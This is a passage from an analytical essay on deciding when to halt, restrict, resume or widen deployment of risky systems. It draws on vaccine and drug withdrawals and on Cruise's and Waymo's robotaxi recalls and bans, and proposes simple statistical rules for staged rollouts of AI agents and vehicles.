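| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | 6 cases in about 6.8 million doses | Pause | 6 weeks from authorisation |
| Vioxx, 2004 | 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events, against 26 on placebo | Withdrawal | 4½ years from the first worrying trial |
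| Cruise, 2023 | 1 crash and an incomplete account of it | Suspension of permits | 22 days from the crash |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | A rising number of illegal passes | Software fix, then a recall | 38 days from the first known event to the decision |
| Waymo on freeways, May 2026 | 7 cars in closed lanes on one day | Restriction by Waymo | 1 day |
| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | 3 cars in a closure, 1 car trying to pass police, and a failed fix | Restriction by California | 6 days from the closure incident |

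### RotaShield and the cost of stopping

In trials of the vaccine RotaShield, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, compared with one of 4,633 infants given a placebo. Chance could easily explain the difference. The FDA approved the vaccine in August 1998, and the label listed intussusception as a possible side effect.

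By July 1999, the US government had received 15 reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, in infants given the rotavirus vaccine. In 12 of them, symptoms began within a week of a dose. Before the vaccine, about 51 in 100,000 infants in New York went to hospital with the condition each year. At that rate, about 15 cases would occur by chance in the week after 1.5 million doses, so the number of reports was not obviously too high.

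The CDC still recommended a pause. Doctors report only a fraction of cases, so 12 reports probably meant many more illnesses. Most of the cases followed the first of the three doses, which coincidence would not explain. Early counts from places in California and Minnesota with fuller records also suggested an increased risk, but were too small to be conclusive. Pausing did little harm because the American rotavirus season was still several months away.

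The maker withdrew the vaccine in October. Murphy and colleagues (2001) later compared 429 infants who had the condition with 1,763 who did not, and estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Later estimates settled near one in 10,000, a rate that would have produced about one extra case in the original trials.

The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each ran a trial of more than 60,000 infants. RotaTeq's trial recorded six cases of intussusception with the vaccine and five with placebo, and Rotarix's recorded six and seven. The trials were large enough to rule out a risk like RotaShield's in the weeks after each dose, but not a smaller one. American surveillance later found about one extra case for every 20,000 to 100,000 infants vaccinated. At that rate, the roughly 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq in its trial would have had 0.3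 to 1.7 extra cases.

Health authorities kept both vaccines because the vaccines prevent far more illness than they cause. By the same reasoning, withdrawing RotaShield everywhere was probably a mistake. Parashar and colleagues (2003) estimated that rotavirus killed one child in 293 worldwide, nearly all in poor countries. A vaccine with a one in 10,000 risk of a usually treatable condition would have saved many lives there, but those countries had no replacement until 2006. Withdrawal was much easier to defend in the United States, where rotavirus killed few children.

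### Why six cases were enough

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and CDC recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine after six women aged 18 to 48 developed clots in the veins that drain the brain and one of them died. The women also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form.

If one person in 100,000 normally develops such a clot each year, chance alone would produce about 2.6 cases on average among 6.8 million people followed for two weeks. Six or more would occur about 5 per cent of the time, so six cases would be suggestive evidence at most.

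The six patients were weak evidence of a general increase in clots, but their low platelets made them overwhelming evidence of an increase in clots combined with low platelets. Before the pandemic, about 8 per cent of patients with these clots had low platelets, according to Sánchez van Kammen and colleagues (2021). The expected number of patients with both conditions is therefore about 0.2, and the probability of six or more is about one in eight million.

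Analysts can make almost any cluster look improbable by defining it narrowly after seeing the cases. In this case the definition already existed, because a week earlier EMA had linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology.

During the ten-day pause, doctors knew what to look for, and the number of known cases rose to 15, 13 of them in women under 50. The pause also gave the agencies time to warn doctors that heparin, a usual treatment for clots, could make these patients worse.

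The vaccine had not changed when use resumed. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would cause about seven cases of the clotting disorder and prevent about 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. For women 50 and over, it estimated that a million doses would cause about one case and prevent 394 deaths. The agencies added a warning and let vaccination continue for all adults. In May 2022, when other vaccines were plentiful, the FDA restricted this one mainly to people who could not or would not take another.

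### Why Vioxx took so long

The painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes, which are common anyway, so its victims did not stand out. In the trial that ended its sale, patients on placebo had 0.78 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 person-years, and patients on Vioxx had 1.50. A doctor with 20 such patients would see an event about every six years without the drug and every three years with it, too small a difference for any doctor to notice.

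A trial of 8,076 patients had pointed to a possible heart risk in March 2000. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, the maker of Vioxx, argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to test that claim. The FDA added heart risks to the label in 2002, and the drug stayed on sale until September 2004, when Merck's own placebo-controlled trial showed the harm.

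Jüni and colleagues (2004) combined the trials available by the end of 2000 and found that Vioxx already appeared to raise the risk of a heart attack 2.3-fold, a result that chance would rarely produce. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from trials and one health plan to the whole country, but even a tenth as many cases would be a very large harm.

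Vioxx did have a benefit. In the 2000 trial, 56 patients on Vioxx had ulcers, bleeding or similar stomach problems, compared with 121 on naproxen. Restricting the drug in 2001 to patients with a high risk of ulcers and a low risk of heart disease would have kept much of that benefit. Regulators could have defended this restriction even if they thought Merck's explanation was probably right.

### Cruise and the missing part of the video

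Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, lost its right to operate without drivers in California after a single crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said that the video Cruise showed it the next day ended with the first stop. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise's lawyers later concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video over a bad internet connection and had not told officials what it showed.

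On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a later paper for the California State Assembly. It stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension and recalled 950 cars in November. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, turning the pause into a withdrawal.

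The dragging alone would have justified some restriction, because the software had failed to recognise that a person was under the car. But Cruise's incomplete account made a narrow restriction hard to defend, because to choose one, the DMV would have had to rely on Cruise to explain what went wrong and how often it might happen again.

### Waymo and school buses

A routine software update caused Waymo's school-bus problem, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed software that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and drove on while its stop arm was still out.

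Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 30 October, Waymo's internal safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next scheduled release. All 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November, and the formal recall followed on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

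Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when buses pick up and drop off pupils, citing 19 violations. Topka (2025), writing from NHTSA in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company whether it had done so. This would have been a small restriction, covering a few hours a day in one city. But Waymo cars were still driving in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, when one passed a bus that was picking up pupils.

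That incident had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, says that the car stopped and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Even if the November update had fixed the fault it targeted, it could not have prevented this incident.

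On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes that the total number is confidential. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

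The fix may have reduced the number of incidents per day even though most of them came after it. There were about 40 school days between the first known event and the end of the update, and roughly 170 in the following year. If NHTSA's count covers that whole year, about half the incidents would fall after the fix even if the daily number had dropped by three-quarters. But Waymo had said that it repaired every car, so the incidents should have almost stopped, and NHTSA was right to ask what caused the later ones.

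### Waymo on freeways

Waymo restricted its freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and the company limited freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working, and Waymo imposed new restrictions the next day.

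A recall followed in June. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged that restricting freeway driving was the only remedy available at the time. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started driving on freeways again on 25 June. These trips probably carried no public passengers at first, since Engadget did not report the return of freeway rides until 29 July.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that an officer swerved in front of it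 to slow it down.

California's order took effect on 11 November, but the DMV did not announce it until 17 November (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). It changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless operation and testing on every freeway in the state. The DMV cited "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It said this had happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

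Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places that had them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these cities along with the two Californian areas. Waymo kept testing on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, in effect returning freeway driving to an earlier stage.

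On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One covers closed freeway lanes. The other covers cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed. Each recall applies to 4,488 cars, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo described the recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. At the start of December, the California ban was still in force and Waymo had no permanent fix for the closed-lane problem.

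The DMV acted on a specific failure that kept recurring in places where a collision could kill a worker on foot, not on crash statistics. Waymo's published injury rate was 82 per cent below the human benchmark, but that figure covers only surface streets and does not measure safety on freeways.

The lack of collisions was only weak evidence of safety. Even if each entry into a closed lane had a 24 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no collisions in 11 entries.

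An injury earlier in the year had led to no such ban. In January, a Waymo near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The child suffered minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. A careful human driver might also have hit the child, so this single collision was much weaker evidence of a defect than a car driving between cones.

In 2026, California could restrict a company without halting it entirely because new rules let the DMV limit its fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions, according to The Robot Report. Waymo kept its access to city streets, whereas Cruise had earlier lost all of its access at once. The rules also let local emergency officials halt driverless cars in a small area by declaring a temporary no-entry zone that the cars must leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight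 and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### A rule for halting

These decisions turn on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is that the system causes it, whether anyone can undo it, and what a mistaken halt would cost. A simple rule is to compare the expected daily cost of each option:

continue: q × h

narrow: c + (1 − e) × q × h

halt: C

Here q is the probability that the system is causing the harm, and h is the harm per day if it is. C is the daily loss from a full halt, c is the daily loss from a restriction, and e is the share of the harm that the restriction prevents.

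Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new version of its payment agent sends extra money to wrong accounts. If it does, customers lose $5,000 a day that they cannot recover. Halting the agent would cost $1,000 a day in clerks' overtime. Narrowing its authority by requiring a clerk to approve every large payment would cost $200 a day and prevent 90 per cent of the loss. The expected daily cost is $1,500 for continuing, $1,000 for halting and $350 for narrowing, so the developer should narrow the agent's authority.

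If narrowing is impossible, the developer should halt when the probability q exceeds C/h, which is 20 per cent here. If the fault could instead cost customers $500,000 a day, the threshold would fall to 0.2 per cent. For a minor fault, such as a few misspelt invoices, the developer can wait for better evidence before halting.

Only losses that nobody can reverse, such as deaths and leaked secrets, should count in full. If the bank can recall a mistaken payment the same day, h is little more than the cost of the paperwork.

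A halt can cause harm too. If Waymo stops on city streets and people drive the same distance themselves, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles, based on its published rates. Some effects may outlast the halt, since customers who leave may not return and people may still distrust a paused vaccine after officials clear it. The developer should spread these one-off losses over the expected length of the halt and add them to C, which means they raise C more when the halt is short.

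The rule's weakness is that the company has to judge q, usually while losing money every day the system is off. It therefore makes sense to write a few automatic triggers into the gate before launch. The cases suggest three: a severe harm that nobody can undo, a failure that recurs after a fix, and a discovery that the company withheld something important. Any of these should at least narrow the deployment while people who are not responsible for its revenue make the remaining estimates.

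### Why a fix needs fresh exposure

Engineers write a fix to correct particular failures, so its success on those failures is little evidence that it will cover the next variant. In Phoenix the cars missed signs on ramps, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones. Both count as entering a closed freeway, but a fix for one might not prevent the other. A fix is also new software and can introduce new faults, as a routine release did when it caused the school-bus fault.

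Chance can make a useless fix look good. Suppose an agent averages one bad failure a week and its developer steps in after any week with three or more. Chance alone will produce about four such weeks a year. Even if the fix does nothing, the following week will average one failure, which looks like a drop of at least two-thirds.

The rule of three gives the exposure needed to test a fix. If the old version failed once in every m opportunities, 3m opportunities without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate has fallen. Showing that the fix removed at least 90 per cent of the failures takes 30m opportunities without a failure.

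Waymo received 12 school-bus citations over about 37 school days, or about one every three school days. Nine school days without a citation would have been good evidence of some improvement, but showing a 90 per cent reduction would have taken about 90 such days, half a school year. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that, by 5 December 2025, the company believed its updates had "meaningfully improved performance". At most a dozen school days had passed by then since the last car received the updates.

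Driving tests a software fix only if the cars meet the conditions the fix is meant to handle. A million miles on open freeway, for example, do not test whether a car recognises a closed lane. Waymo's 2 July filing on the new software does not report how many closures its cars had met while running it before they returned to the freeways. The summer may have been quiet because the software had improved, or because service was returning gradually and the cars met few closures.

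### What resuming should require

Before resuming, a developer should be able to reproduce the failure, explain it and show that the fix prevents it in both the original cases and new ones. This is easier for an AI agent than for a car, because the developer can replay saved tasks from before the halt and add hundreds of variants.

The system should then return at a smaller stage, with closer supervision and a stricter trigger for halting. After a failed fix, a single recurrence should be enough to halt the deployment again, because it suggests the engineers have misunderstood the cause. The developer should also look for other routes to the same harm, such as the remote worker's misreading of the school bus.

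Sometimes there is nothing to fix, as with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Resuming can then be reasonable if the pause has shown how large the risk is and who bears it, and if users can decide with that knowledge, as patients can when warned about clots. This argument is much weaker for harms to outsiders, such as a road worker who has no say in whether a taxi enters a closed lane.

California's ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrective actions work. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has given no timetable. A numerical target would make the condition for lifting the ban clearer. If cars running the old software entered one in every 100 closures they met, for example, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an entry to show a 90 per cent reduction. It could record these with specialists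 at the wheel, as long as it counted every takeover at a closure as a failure unless it could show that the car would have stayed out.

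## Deciding to widen

A company usually widens a deployment because nothing has gone wrong. This is a weaker reason than the problems that usually prompt a halt, since even a dangerous system can easily get through a small stage without a serious failure. A good decision to widen therefore depends on what other evidence the company has, who judges it, and how large the next step is.

### How Waymo approves a release

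Waymo has published an unusually full account of how it decides whether to widen deployment. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, sets out twelve criteria for judging whether the risk that remains after every precaution is acceptable. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies these criteria before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or changes vehicles.

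| Purpose | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards in the design | System safety | Malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, rated by likelihood and worst plausible harm |
| | Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much damage it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test attached to each written requirement |
| Predicting how the cars will drive | Collision avoidance | Conflicts started by other road users, compared with a reference model such as an attentive human driver |
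| | Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff must retrieve |
| | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in tests and on the road |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High severity | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often engineers still discover new ones |
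| Handling known problems | Conservative severity estimates | Each software bug, rated by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| | Risk management | Every risk above "very low", tracked to a deadline |
| | Field safety | Live monitoring, with the power to suspend some or all of the service |

Some of these criteria, such as system safety and risk management, mainly measure whether staff have finished a task rather than how the cars drive. Predicted collision risk is closest to the crash comparisons that Waymo publishes, but it is a forecast. Engineers simulate how crashes and near misses from testing and earlier operations could have turned out, then estimate a collision rate for the new release.

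Three tiers of people make the decision. Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A safety board approves the targets before the evaluation begins, and approves the release at the end. Setting the targets first makes it harder to lower them for a release that the company badly wants.

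The committee and the board weigh the twelve results by judgement rather than by formula, and no criterion formally outranks the others. A single event can still block a release or restrict a service already running, and Favarò and colleagues say both have happened.

The board also decides how far the release may go, by setting four limits:

- **Conditions.** The board chooses which new conditions to allow, such as denser fog.
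- **Rollout window.** The release spreads through the fleet and each city on a planned schedule, with extra monitoring at the start.
- **Maximum mileage.** The board caps the total miles that the fleet may drive.
- **Distribution of mileage.** The board divides the miles among cities according to how well Waymo understands each one. Two cities may both have rain that the cars can handle, but one may have much more of it.

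Favarò and colleagues publish none of the numerical targets. One threshold for high-severity situations is printed as "X%". They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. That is a fair reason not to propose an industry standard, but it doesn't explain why Waymo cannot publish its own targets. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether a release passed comfortably or barely.

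The company also judges its own work. A separate internal team writes the safety case, the structured argument that the process works, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Traffic law is one of the twelve criteria, yet Waymo released software that led its cars to pass stopped school buses in 2025. The tests may have missed the relevant situation, or the target may have allowed a few violations, but Waymo has not published enough to show which.

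### California's permit ladder

Under California's rules of April 2026, a regulator decides when a company can move to the next stage of deployment. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can offer a commercial service. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets minimum distances for testing and for later changes to a permit.

| Vehicle | Test miles in each phase | Further test miles to change a permit |
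|---|---|---|
| Low-speed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Light | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy, over 10,000 pounds | 500,000 | 250,000 |

A truck maker may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in each phase outside California. For any vehicle, seven kinds of change need new approval: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a new area, a new vehicle model, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, different days or hours, and lifting a restriction such as a ban on driving in fog. A new software version and a larger fleet are not on the list, though either could change the risk more than an extra hour of service. Waymo's internal review covers both.

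The company must also submit a description of its safety case, which the law firm Covington says must cover at least 14 areas. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies describe how their evidence supports the case but need not submit all of that evidence. The department may consult outside experts, but its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) acknowledges that the approach "preserves the self-certification model".

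The department can grant a permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a term that Covington notes the rules don't define. California therefore publishes a number for distance but not for safety. Waymo has safety numbers but keeps them private.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticizes current safety standards for concentrating on specific hazards that engineers have identified. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads would be more dangerous than today's, yet investigators might find no particular defect to fix. A comparison with human crash rates, like Waymo's, should reveal the problem, but California's rules do not require one.

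Other states require less. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan et al., 2026) found that in January 2026 Georgia had no permit specific to automated vehicles, while Arizona let companies certify themselves. The main check on expansion in Atlanta is therefore Waymo's own safety board. In California, a paid passenger service needs permission from a second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, which cleared Waymo to enter Sacramento and San Diego in August 2026 (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

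### What 50,000 miles can establish

California is the only state that requires a set number of test miles, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*. Even if all 50,000 required miles were free of crashes, which the rules do not require, the 95 per cent upper bound on the injury crash rate would be 60 per million miles, by the rule of three (3/n after n clean exposures). Human drivers on the streets Waymo uses have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles.

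| Clean miles | Upper bound as a multiple of the human injury-crash rate | Chance of a clean record if the cars are twice as dangerous as human drivers | The same if they are ten times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 32 | 83% | 39% |
| 50,000 | 16 | 69% | 15% |
| 500,000 | 1.6 | 2% | under 0.01% |

Showing that the cars are no worse than human drivers would take about 800,000 incident-free miles. The 500,000 miles required of trucks are much closer to that, but trucks drive mostly on freeways and need a different benchmark. Either distance would give almost no evidence about death rates.

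Fifty thousand miles of testing can expose common faults. If a car gets stuck once every 10,000 miles on average, the test has a 99 per cent chance of catching it. California also makes applicants report hard braking and any time staff had to rescue a driverless car, so the department will learn about problems that hurt nobody. The requirement is a reasonable way to reject systems that are plainly unready.

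A clean 50,000-mile test is much less useful for deciding how many cars to allow afterwards. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about two hours. A newcomer could finish its test, receive its permit and drive a million miles in a few months. The test alone could not rule out 60 injury crashes over those million miles, compared with about four for human drivers. Requiring hundreds of millions of test miles would make approval impossible, so it is better to limit how fast the company can expand its fleet.

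### How large the next stage can be

The rule of three gives a simple limit on growth. Suppose a system completes n exposures without a serious failure, and the next stage will have m. The failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so the average number of failures in the next stage could be as high as

m × 3/n = 3m/n

The next stage could bring three failures if it is the same size as the failure-free record, and 30 if it is ten times as large.

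This bound is an average, and bad luck could add to it. Suppose y failures occur across the two stages and the failure rate does not change. Each has a probability of m/(m + n) of falling in the second stage, so the probability that all of them do is

(m/(m + n))^y

The chance of 32 or more failures in a tenfold expansion is (10/11)^32, or just under 5 per cent. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident of seeing no more than 31 failures, close to the simple rule's limit of 30. For a stage equal to the record so far, the limit is four, compared with three under the simple rule.

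Smaller steps help because they give the developer more chances to stop. An agent that fails badly once in 5,000 tasks has an 82 per cent chance of completing a pilot of 1,000 tasks without such a failure. The table shows three ways to expand from that pilot to a total of about a million tasks, assuming the developer checks the results only at the end of each stage and stops after any stage with a failure.

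| Plan | Stages, including the pilot | Average number of bad failures before the developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Double the total at each stage | 11 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the total by ten at each stage | 4 | 4 |
| Go straight to a million | 2 | 164 |

Most of the benefit comes from having any intermediate stages at all. Doubling the volume at each stage avoids two or three more failures than multiplying it by ten, but it adds seven stages. The developer must also wait at each gate for late reports. If customers discover misdirected payments only at the end of the month, a developer that doubles its volume every week will pass several gates before the first complaint arrives.

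A *harm budget* makes the choice explicit. The developer decides how many failures, B, it could tolerate in the next stage and sets

m = Bn/3

Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 payments without a serious error, a typical error would cost $2,000, and the developer has set aside $60,000 to compensate customers. That would cover 30 errors. To set the size of the next stage, the developer multiplies the 10,000 completed payments by 30 and divides by 3, which gives 100,000 payments. If an error could cost $200,000, the money would cover only 0.3 of an error, and the next stage could have only 1,000 payments. The developer should divide by 4.7 instead of 3 after one serious error, and by 6.3 after two.

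At a budget of 0.3, total exposure grows by only 10 per cent per stage, so going from 1,000 tasks to a million would take more than 70 stages, which is longer than any company will wait. For harms this severe, it makes more sense to cap the size of each payment or require a person's approval than to rely on slow growth.

The rule is too strict when the developer can stop in the middle of a stage. If an agent makes 5,000 payments a day and the developer can notice a failure and switch the agent off within two days, about 10,000 payments are at risk however long the stage lasts, so m should be about 10,000. The rule is also too strict when there is good evidence from elsewhere, such as a long record with a similar version, because it counts only evidence from the pilot.

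The rule makes little difference for Waymo on city streets. Waymo had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, so it would have at most about eight on average over the same distance again, compared with about 57 for human drivers.

The rule can also be too lenient because it assumes that the next stage resembles the last one and that failures are independent. If failures cluster by customer, going from 100 firms to 1,000 could expose 30 firms to a serious fault, even after a million tasks without a failure at the first 100.

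### The dispute over delay

The growth rule accounts for the harm a new system may do but not the harm it may prevent. Kalra and Groves (2017) made prevented harm central to the debate on driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good*, which compares two policies for the United States. One allows the cars to be sold once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and the other only once they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

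RAND researchers ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly people buy autonomous cars and how quickly the cars improve. Waiting for safer cars did not save more lives in the long term in any of them. In an example from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), cars that go on sale in 2020 at 10 per cent safer than human drivers save 1.1 million lives by 2070, while cars that go on sale in 2040 at 90 per cent safer save 580,000.

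Very little of that difference comes from the initial 10 per cent improvement in safety. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars did 5 per cent of the driving and were 10 per cent safer, they would save about 185 lives a year. The large savings depend on the assumptions that early sales lead to rapid improvement, so that the cars are 90 per cent safer by 2035, and that people start adopting them 20 years sooner.

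The argument for early mass release depends on whether the cars need a mass market to improve. Waymo's experience suggests they do not. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, which is less than 0.01 per cent of what Americans drive in a year. A larger fleet might have reached that safety record sooner, but a staged release in a few cities was enough. Kalra and Groves compared early sale with waiting, and staging is a third option that allows much of the learning while exposing far fewer people to risk.

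Once the cars are known to be safer than human drivers, staging still causes harm by leaving more miles to human drivers. Suppose opening a city to everyone would replace 500,000 miles of human driving a month. At Waymo's published rates, waiting three months would lead to four or five extra injury crashes. But if a newcomer with only 50,000 miles and no injury crashes opened immediately, its cars could have up to 90 injury crashes in those three months, compared with about six for human drivers. The case for expanding quickly therefore grows stronger as evidence of safety accumulates, but it is a poor reason to skip the early stages.

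Critics of the RAND argument object to its standard, *positive risk balance*, which means that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver, usually judged by deaths (*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, 2020). In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and Widen consider this standard necessary but not sufficient.

One of their objections concerns who gets hurt. They cite the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which the public might reject even though it saves 900 lives overall. In Koopman's own, more extreme example, deaths on American roads fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Nobody expects this to happen, but the example shows that most people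 care about more than the total number of deaths. A milder version, in which road workers bear more of the risk, is plausible.

They also object that a good average safety record does not excuse negligence. A human driver who runs a red light cannot use an otherwise excellent record as a defense, and Koopman thinks a computer should not be able to either. This is a sound reason to fix the fault, but a weaker reason to withdraw a fleet that prevents many more injuries than the fault causes.

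Another objection is that early crash rates are a poor guide to later ones. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a defective update or a citywide power cut could cause many crashes at once. A record of separate, unrelated crashes is little help in estimating that risk. The objection supports Waymo's gradual rollout of each release, which limits how many cars a bad update can reach before someone notices.

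Koopman and Widen also argued that nobody could yet measure the effect on deaths, because robotaxi companies had only one to three million miles each. Waymo now has enough miles to determine the effect on injuries on city streets, but not the effect on deaths.

Koopman proposes replacing the single average with a set of minimum standards, all of which a company must meet. The cars should match human drivers overall, avoid substantially raising the risk to any identifiable group, obey traffic law except with good reason, and have no unresolved defects that would justify a recall. He agrees that there is no reason to wait for perfection once the cars meet every standard.

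It is hard to prove that no group is worse off. Detecting a doubling in all injury crashes takes about 2.7 million miles of driving. Detecting a doubling for a group that suffers one in every hundred of those crashes takes about 270 million miles, roughly as far as Waymo had driven by June 2026. A regulator that demanded such proof for every group before allowing wider use would cause the delay that Kalra and Groves warn against.

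A more practical approach is to base widening on the overall safety record and restrict the service wherever a particular danger appears, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but let its city service continue. Kalra herself does not favour releasing cars that are barely better than average. She fears that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thinks the right point for release is probably "somewhere in between".

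### Drugs that reach patients before the proof

A critic quoted by Schneier in *AI vs. Human Drivers* compares early release to a drug trial, where a company whose cancer drug kills a patient cannot excuse itself by saying that people would die of cancer anyway. But drug regulators sometimes widen access before the evidence is complete, and their record shows what tends to go wrong.

Since 1992, the FDA has granted *accelerated approval* to some drugs for serious conditions. The company first shows that the drug has an effect on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better (ICER, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, 2026). Some patients gain years. The leukaemia drug Gleevec reached the market this way in 2001, and later trials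 confirmed its benefit.

Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals, treating each use of a drug separately. The FDA has converted 189 (54 per cent) to full approval, 45 (13 per cent) have ended in withdrawal, and 110 (32 per cent) are still pending. About one in five of those with a final outcome ended in withdrawal.

Most of the failed drugs were ineffective rather than dangerous. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026) reports that 8 per cent of all accelerated approvals were withdrawn for lack of benefit, 3 per cent for lack of a trial and 2 per cent for safety. An ineffective drug can still harm patients through its side effects or by keeping them from taking something better.

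Many confirmatory trials run late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 drug applications with accelerated approval had unfinished trials, and that 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* examines studies that were still unfinished in January 2026, past their original deadlines.

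A drug can stay on sale for years after a trial fails to show that it works. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

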